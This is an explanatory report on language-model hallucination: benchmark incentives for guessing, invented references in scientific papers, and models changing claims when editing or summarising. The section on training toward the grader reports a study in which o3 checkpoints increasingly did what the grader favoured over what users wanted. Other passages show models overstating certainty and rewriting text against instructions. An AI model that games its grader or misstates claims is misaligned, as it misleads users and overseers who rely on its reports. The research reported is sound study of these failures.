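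Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may give less credit for expressing uncertainty than for a false answer. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, network designs and training methods, such scoring can favour models that guess even if nobody trains a model on the benchmark itself.

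### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without telling the models how answers would be scored. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and missing answers when the prompt did not mention scoring. The last two columns give the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point. The "wrong" and "no answer" columns are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

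| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the rule, and they abstained more as the stated penalty rose. So they had been guessing partly because they had no instructions. But they still answered too often, and at penalties of 3 and 9 every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so these results are a poor guide to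 which company's model is best.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% to 15% and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. It also lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model used the comparison to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

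The method identified many false answers from disagreement among a model's own answers, without an outside source of facts. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly used agreement between samples to measure confidence. A model can therefore contain usable information about its errors and still output them as facts.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

Newer models vary widely in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is in effect how often a model guesses instead of holding back when it doesn't get the answer right.

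In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

The guessing rate is different from the share of all answers that are false. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of questions a model got right minus the percentage it got wrong. This score makes it possible to estimate the full breakdown. All figures below are percentages.

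| Model (reasoning effort) | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11 | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | about 57 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, and a guessing rate close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave far more right answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about six times as many wrong ones. Which of the two is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. If it loses nine times as many, Argon scores about +30 and Fable 5.2 about −29.

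The guessing rate can also rise as a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, abstains on 40 and confidently gets 10 wrong. Its guessing rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on, it still gets the same 10 wrong, but its guessing rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%. This may explain some of the difference in guessing rate between a very accurate model and a less accurate one.

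Figures from different tests may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51% for the same model. One "hallucination rate" may be the share of errors among all answers to everyday questions, while another is the share of errors among only the hard questions that a model did not answer correctly.

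### What the spread can show

All these models began with next-token training, yet their guessing rates on the same test range from 4% to 59%. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues identifies a pressure toward guessing in this training, but the wide range of rates means that this pressure doesn't determine how often the finished model guesses.

Changes within a single company support the same conclusion. On the previous version of the test, OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained on SimpleQA. It led the first version of the ranking in November 2025 mainly because of its high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Google had a model with a guessing rate of 4%.

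The rate can change without any training. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort, a setting that makes the model reason less before it answers. Longer reasoning may turn some honest refusals into plausible but wrong answers, though these two figures alone can't establish that.

Companies rarely publish enough to isolate the effect of post-training. Their models also differ in size, design and pretraining text, and Artificial Analysis tests the finished products, so these figures don't show how often the base models would have guessed. A better experiment would start from one base model, vary only the post-training, and measure how often each resulting model guesses.

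Pretraining could still contribute to good abstention despite the spread. Gemini 4 Argon answered about half of the questions and was right on roughly 96% of those. If it had chosen which questions to answer at random, it could have reached that accuracy only by being able to answer nearly every question correctly. It must therefore have had good information about which questions it could answer correctly. That information could come from pretraining, since base models are often well calibrated, but later training could also have created or improved it.

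A model does not need much knowledge to recognize when to abstain. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest guessing rate, though it is far smaller than the other models. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can abstain, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

Incentives may explain part of the spread. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) also argued that scoring without a penalty for errors encourages guessing. Its main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But other gains can outweigh this incentive. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, even though its guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%.

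### Problems with answers that can be worked out

GPT-6 Astra guessed on half of the factual questions it failed, but it reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave it in *TheoPhysEval*. Each calculation would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its correct answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

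These results are strong evidence that a language model can do more than repeat what people have written. The problems were unpublished, and where the model's answers differed from the experts' solutions, copying the experts would have produced the wrong answer. With 50 problems, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, so the model very likely solves most problems of this type.

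The contrast with factual recall matches Kalai and colleagues' distinction between learnable patterns and arbitrary facts, because the answer to a well-defined calculation follows from general rules that a model can apply to new problems.

It is much less clear how much of this ability comes from pretraining. Developers can directly reward correct answers to well-defined calculations, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GPT-6 Astra has had both kinds of training, so we can't tell from its 49 correct answers how much each contributed. Those answers were also to well-posed problems, so they give little indication of how the model behaves when a question has no answer or the evidence is incomplete.

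### Training toward truth or toward the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts. In arithmetic, a program can grade the answers, which makes this almost the same as rewarding truth. For an essay or a literature summary, the grader is usually a person or another language model, and either may accept a false answer. Kalai and colleagues note that even on mathematical problems, language-model judges sometimes mark long incorrect responses as correct.

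An unreliable grader can cancel the benefit of penalising errors. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, and scoring is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With a perfect grader, answering has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should abstain. If the grader instead accepts all right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the chance of acceptance rises to 58% and the expected score to +0.16. Training then favours answering, even though the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

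A model might also learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured.

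The experiment suggests that more reinforcement learning doesn't always bring a model closer to what users want, which for factual questions is usually the truth. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader will be truthful where the grader can detect errors, but may be less truthful elsewhere. However, the experiment covered a single training run, studied preferences that the researchers had instilled, and didn't measure factual accuracy, so it doesn't show that released models lie to please graders.

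### What each stage can take credit for

The best evidence for pretraining's contribution is the ordinary trivia in *TruthfulQA*. Larger GPT-3 models, trained only to predict text, answered it more truthfully than smaller ones. Much of models' factual knowledge therefore comes from pretraining. Pretraining probably also gives them some information about which of their answers are unreliable, since changing the prompt was enough to make the largest GPT-3 withhold answers that were mostly false. On the same evidence, pretraining is partly responsible for the popular misconceptions that models repeat, since larger models repeated them at least as readily as small ones.

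Later training has more influence on whether a model acts on what it knows. It can make a model abstain or guess, and it can reward right answers where someone can check them. It probably accounts for much of the difference between guessing rates of 4% and 59%, although differences in pretraining may contribute. For difficult calculations, assigning a percentage to each stage would be arbitrary, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct attempts that the model already makes at least occasionally, and pretraining makes the first such attempts likely.

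## Drafting scientific text: invented references and false claims

When a scientist asks a language model to draft a passage, the model supplies the claims, and often the references, as well as the wording. Two case reports from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, show most of the ways this can go wrong.

### Two early tests of ChatGPT

Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT on two medical subjects they were working on. They first asked for a paragraph on how homocysteine, an amino acid that builds up in some inherited disorders, weakens bone. ChatGPT named three mechanisms. Two were correct: homocysteine inhibits the cells that build bone, and the cells that break bone down become overactive. The third combined real findings into a false claim, that homocysteine interferes with a change to the bone protein osteocalcin that depends on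 vitamin K. A lack of vitamin K does affect bone in this way, and homocysteine can reduce the production of osteocalcin, but homocysteine does not affect the vitamin K step.

They then asked for references. ChatGPT listed five papers, each with an ID number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. None of the titles existed, and the ID numbers belonged to unrelated papers, one about titanium staples in surgery. When they asked for more recent references, ChatGPT gave the same list with different years.

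The other request was for an essay on the liver in late-onset Pompe disease, a rare metabolic disorder. Doctors had reported liver involvement in the infantile form, but Alkaissi and McFarlane knew of no such reports for the late-onset form. ChatGPT confidently wrote the essay anyway. Alkaissi and McFarlane had chosen the subject because their own unpublished data hinted at a connection, so the essay's main claim may be true. Making that claim in a scientific paper would still be a fault, because readers assume somebody has evidence for a plain statement.

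A later model did better on claims than on references. Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, had ChatGPT-4 write a review of fertility preservation, their own speciality. Twenty-three of the 27 statements that needed a citation were correct. Nine of the 25 references were correct in every detail, 12 had a real title but errors elsewhere, and four were invented. One of the false statements was wrong by a single term, saying that the second cell division in sperm formation produces "secondary spermatocytes" instead of spermatids.

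### Invented references in published work

References to works that do not exist are easier to count than other false statements, because a database search can usually show whether a work exists. In the largest count so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, and attributed the excess to language models.

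In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. If the trends continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

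Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found far fewer invented references in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, they checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and identified 4,046 as invented, in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

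Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and its validation did not estimate how many invented references the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as invention.

Both studies show a rise in invented references, with the sharpest increase starting in mid-2024. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

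Topaz began the audit after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary that Topaz was using it to polish, according to an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz, who studies AI, had checked the references for this very problem but missed the invented one, which the journal's editor noticed.

Other groups have examined conferences and a cross-section of publishers:

| Publications | Number checked | Share with an invented or untraceable reference |
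|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, 2024 | 7,236 | about 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS conference, 2025 | 4,841 | 1.1% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | just over 4,000 | about 1.6% |

The first two rows come from *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of the main conferences on language technology. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe searched a database for each cited title and checked the unmatched ones by hand. The NeurIPS figure comes from the detection company GPTZero, which found 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers. Each paper had passed review by three to five experts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's data.

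The last row comes from *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), which describes an analysis by *Nature*'s journalists and the company Grounded AI. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. The true share of all the ranked publications is probably higher, since the journalists did not check the rest by hand. Even if only those 65 were affected, the same share of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 would be more than 110,000.

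Automatic flags are not reliable enough to use alone. In 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications, the flagged references turned out to be genuine. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented, under a deliberately strict standard. All 30 were in recent papers. At SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in the study, the count rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

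Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes them hard to recognise as careless work. But Topaz and colleagues found a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that all 13 invented references in a set of 50 AI survey papers were in four of the papers.

It is less clear how many invented references editors and reviewers catch. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. But Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers remove a large share. Both findings can be true, because Zhao and colleagues' comparison would exclude any preprint that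 journals rejected over its references.

None of these counts includes references to real papers that don't support the sentence citing them. Zhao and colleagues think such miscitations are more common than invented references and harder to detect, but their data don't measure them. Miscitation was already a familiar problem before language models, so a count would need a baseline from earlier years.

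### Regular in form, arbitrary in content

Naddaf and Quill examine an invented reference that shows why this task is difficult for models. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022. Schleider has published on single-session interventions and has written papers with the other two. The volume matches the year, the page range is plausible, and the digital identifier starts like the journal's real ones.

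Next-token training can produce invented references. A model can learn the format from every bibliography in the corpus, and from many of them it can also learn which authors work together and what their titles sound like. The combination of details that identifies one article may occur only a few times. A model can therefore predict most tokens of a reference well without having stored the article. When it writes a reference, each part can be likely given the parts before it, even though no such article exists. Bibliographies, like obituaries, also contain no examples of a writer saying they don't know.

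Small errors add up too. If a reference has ten details and a model recalls each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of its references will be entirely correct. Similarly, Safrai and Orwig found that 84% of the references had a real title but only 36% were correct in every detail.

If rarity is the cause, models should invent more references on topics with less literature. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also asked ten models for "seminal and foundational" works, which many later texts mention, and for "recent and influential" ones. All ten invented more references when asked for recent works, and the overall rate rose from 55.0% to 74.1%. The singleton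 bound alone cannot account for such rates, so the imperfect storage that Kalai and colleagues suspected probably matters too.

Across all of Naser's prompts, the rate of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models worked without a search tool, and most were small or are now old. The rates are also too high, because Naser counted a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a database record, and a check of the near-matches found that about 95% were genuine. Newer models were not always better. Haiku 4.5 invented more than its predecessor, while GPT-5-mini invented far less than GPT-4o-mini but also offered fewer than half as many references.

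Agreement between answers was a useful filter. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, it was real 88.9% of the time, and when at least three models gave it, 95.6% of the time. The voting argument predicts this because a reference can be garbled in many ways, so errors are unlikely to match. But the filter will tend to favor famous works, which several models are more likely to reproduce.

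It also depends on invented references staying scattered. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist but that other papers cite. Once several papers repeat the same invented reference, it is a shared error, and a model trained on those papers may learn it as firmly as a real one.

### Search tools

A more direct remedy is to have the system look papers up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for relevant papers and gives the results to the model, which then writes an answer based on them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains how specialised academic search tools can add a check to this:

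1. The software labels each paper it has found, for example R1 and R2.
2. The model writes its answer and cites papers by label.
3. An ordinary program compares every label with the list of papers found. If one does not match, the model has to try again.
4. The program, not the model, fills in the full references from the database.

The model never writes out a title or an identifier, so it cannot invent one. Tay tested 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checking service matched 93 of the 100 with confidence, though 14 of those had minor errors such as a wrong year. Tay checked the other seven by hand and found that all were real works with faulty records. Finding no invented references in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true invention rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the rate when models write references from memory.

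Search alone does not give the same protection. Tay cites a 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues in which the chatbots Bing and Perplexity invented references even though they search the web, while the academic tools Elicit and SciSpace invented essentially none. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references kept increasing through 2025, while search features were spreading. They suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may even come from authors not checking citations that assistants find and format automatically.

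The program in step 3 can confirm that R1 is among the papers found, but not that R1 contains the claim the model attributes to it. The model may have taken the claim from R2 or overstated R1's result. Some newer tools compare a claim with the full text of the cited paper and grade the support. Tay considers these tools helpful but not foolproof, because a language model or similar system does the grading. Retrieval therefore removes most invented references, but the writer still has to determine whether the claim is true, which is harder.

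### Ten answers to the same hypothesis

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeating the identical prompt ten times, and compared the answers with the articles' findings. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

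| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all hypotheses | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct answers, hypotheses the study did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses answered wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the articles supported most of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues adjust it for chance by comparing it with coin-flipping and get 60%, which Washington State University's *AI gets a D* repeats as about 60% better than chance. But even if GPT-5 mini had been right about every supported hypothesis, its two accuracy figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

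Suppose 80% of the hypotheses were supported. GPT-5 mini must then have answered "true" for about 96% of the supported hypotheses and 84% of the unsupported ones. A "true" answer would raise the probability that a hypothesis was supported only from 80% to 82%. The rare "false" answers would be more informative, raising the probability that a hypothesis was unsupported from 20% to 50%.

Cicek and colleagues emphasise ChatGPT's inconsistency and recommend asking a question several times. Its consistent errors are a bigger problem for a writer, because repeating the question doesn't reveal them. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 20% of its answers, and about 70% of those wrong answers (13.9 percentage points) were about hypotheses that it got wrong all ten times. Repeating a request is more useful for detecting invented references, which vary from one answer to the next.

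The bias toward "true" has at least two plausible sources. Journals mostly publish hypotheses that the data supported, so in the training text a formally worded hypothesis usually comes before a report that it was supported. Post-training may also have taught the model to agree with users. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only models that had already been through post-training.

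Cicek and colleagues point out that an unsupported hypothesis is not necessarily false, since a study may have been too small to detect an effect. Some of ChatGPT's "wrong" answers may therefore be true, but they would still be errors in a literature review, which has to report what the studies found. GPT-5 mini was a small model, well behind the best models of late 2026, so its accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. Comparing any newer model with a program that always answers "true" would be a useful test.

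### Rules for authors

Journals and conferences generally let authors use language models but hold the authors responsible for the result. ACM's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, posted on the site of one of its conferences, allows authors to generate text, tables, data and even citations with these tools if they fully disclose the use.

arXiv has the most prominent penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. The examples that 404 Media quotes include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Using a model for drafting, editing or analysis is still allowed, according to The Next Web.

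Dietterich also announced that later submissions would first need acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and in some cases arXiv will then require peer-reviewed work, typically for three submissions. It normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

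Publishers' responses to invented references vary, judging by what they told Naddaf and Quill:

- Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them. It may correct a published paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is sound.
- Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject a submission, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.
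- The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected every 2026 submission in which it confirmed an invented reference. About 1,000 manuscripts had contained references that software flagged.
- Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references, and does not let the authors resubmit the work.

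Enforcement after publication is much weaker. When Topaz and colleagues completed their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The rules also focus on invented references, the easiest error to prove. Citing a real paper for something it does not contain misleads readers at least as much, but it leaves no incontrovertible evidence that the author failed to check.

### Checking a claim that a model supplied

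The failures above suggest what a writer needs to do before keeping a claim that came from a model:

1. **Open the cited work.** Compare its title, authors, journal and year with the reference. A working identifier is not enough, because the PubMed numbers that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane all led to real papers. An entry in Google Scholar is not enough either if it shows only that others have cited the work.
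2. **Find the passage that supports the claim.** It should concern the same population and outcome, report an effect in the same direction, and be as confident as the sentence that cites it.
3. **Check the links between facts.** Each part of the homocysteine paragraph was close to something true, and a writer who looked up only osteocalcin and vitamin K would have found plenty of support. The false part was the connection to homocysteine.
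4. **Look for contrary results.** A model that calls most hypotheses true will seldom volunteer that a study failed to support one. Searching for null findings by name is a better test than asking the model again.
5. **Ask whether anyone has studied the question.** If a search of the literature finds no evidence, as with the liver in late-onset Pompe disease, the writer should delete the claim or label it as a conjecture, however plausible it sounds.

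## Editing and summarising scientific text: when the author's claims change

When a scientist asks a model to edit, summarise or translate a text, the model should preserve the text's claims, whether or not they are true. A tendency toward truth would not by itself make a model a good editor, and it could do harm if the model replaced an unusual claim with the one most writers make.

### One sentence and four edits

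Here is an invented sentence from a trial report: "In this randomised trial of 2,400 adults over 65 with heart failure, the drug did not significantly reduce mortality at one year (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.13), although regular use was associated with lower mortality."

A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients on the drug died at a lower rate than patients on the placebo. The interval runs from a rate 22% lower to one 13% higher, so the trial leaves open whether the drug helps, harms or does nothing. Each of these edits reads fluently:

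| Change | Edited wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | "the drug significantly reduced mortality at one year" | False, because the interval includes 1 |
| No evidence of an effect becomes evidence of no effect | "the drug had no effect on mortality at one year" | Unsupported, because the interval also allows a 22% reduction |
| Association becomes cause | "although regular use lowered mortality" | Unsupported, because people who take their medicine regularly may be healthier in other ways |
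| Wider population | "in adults with heart failure, the drug does not significantly reduce mortality" | Unsupported, because the trial included nobody aged 65 or under |

A careful reader can catch the first edit without seeing the original, because it contradicts the interval printed beside it. The other three edits are consistent with the printed numbers and may be true, so a reader can tell that the claim has changed only by comparing them with the original or with the study itself.

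*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls treating a non-significant result as "no effect" the most dangerous error in reading trials. It recommends comparing the confidence interval with both the no-effect value and the smallest difference that would matter to patients. This trial has not ruled out a 10% lower death rate, which could be large enough to matter.

People also often infer from a non-significant result that there was no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites an analysis of 137 negative statements in published abstracts. The writers made this mistake in 23% of them and correctly reported only that the result was non-significant in just 18%. A model that has learned how abstracts usually read may therefore introduce the mistake when editing an abstract that avoided it.

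### Language editing

A language model can change an author's claim even when asked only to correct the grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. By a numerical measure of meaning, the models' revisions differed more from the drafts than the students' own revisions did, and the differences remained large when the models were asked to make only minimal or grammatical changes.

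One student had argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the premise to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. The essays were opinion pieces, and the measure picks up changes in style as well as meaning, so the experiment does not show how often edits to scientific papers change a claim.

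In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied only changes in how certain scientific claims sound. Five models paraphrased 397 research findings, and another model judged whether each paraphrase expressed more or less certainty than the original. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty, depending on which model wrote them. The five models also rewrote the findings as news. Across both tasks, three of them raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

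These percentages are rough because people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain. But the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did.

With greedy decoding, models changed authors' claims more often, mostly by making them sound more certain. Greedy decoding can remove scattered errors from factual answers, but in editing it may remove an author's caution if firmer wording is more common.

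Belem and colleagues also told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the average share of changed paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed the bias toward confidence but left most of the individual errors.

Asking a language model to make prose more compelling can lead it to strengthen the claims too. In a preliminary test on synthetic paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make cautious text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Strict rules against adding claims eliminated new superlatives, but 60–63% of the revisions still departed from the evidence, often because the models had removed hedges.

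The most direct evidence about manuscripts comes from a very small study, *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026). It compared edits by GPT-4o and a professional copyeditor on eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. Of GPT-4o's 83 changes for readability, 51 improved the text, 20 were neutral and 12 made it worse. The copyeditor made 21 such changes, and 19 were improvements. GPT-4o also removed ten pieces of key information, including citations and a reference to a table.

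The model had instructions to point out unclear text instead of revising it. The copyeditor flagged seven unclear passages, but the model flagged none and rewrote them according to its own interpretation. This is a serious problem for authors writing in a second language, who could benefit most from a cheap editor but may find it hardest to notice when a fluent sentence no longer means what they intended.

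Repeated editing makes changes to an author's claims more likely. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and found that 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports tests of longer editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, three leading models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content through infrequent but severe errors.

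A writer can limit the damage by asking for specific corrections instead of a "polished" version, and by having the model return only the sentences it changed. Each round should start from the last text the author approved, not from the model's latest output. If a passage is unclear, the author should explain what it means before anyone rewrites it.

### Summarising

A summary has to leave things out, and the details that limit a claim are easy to lose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted three ways of broadening a result:

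- replacing a specific or quantified group with a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- changing the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised this as showing that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and made a general claim of safety instead.

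The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broader claim that was absent from the abstract. The second column is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
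| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee could only guess why. They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with those experts had written for the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Some of these changes would not mislead anyone. In one of their examples, the summary keeps the abstract's population, its comparison and the words "associated with", and mainly changes "was" to "is". They also did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader claims, but a summary should still leave that judgment to its reader.

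These models date from 2023 to early 2025, but later ones make similar changes. When Belem and colleagues had five models summarise 500 abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims they could match between abstract and summary differed in certainty. Increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers had not yet validated their method for whole documents against human judgments.

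Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broadened conclusion by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it made paraphrases more confident. The two studies measured different things, but a writer should not rely on this setting to prevent overstated claims.

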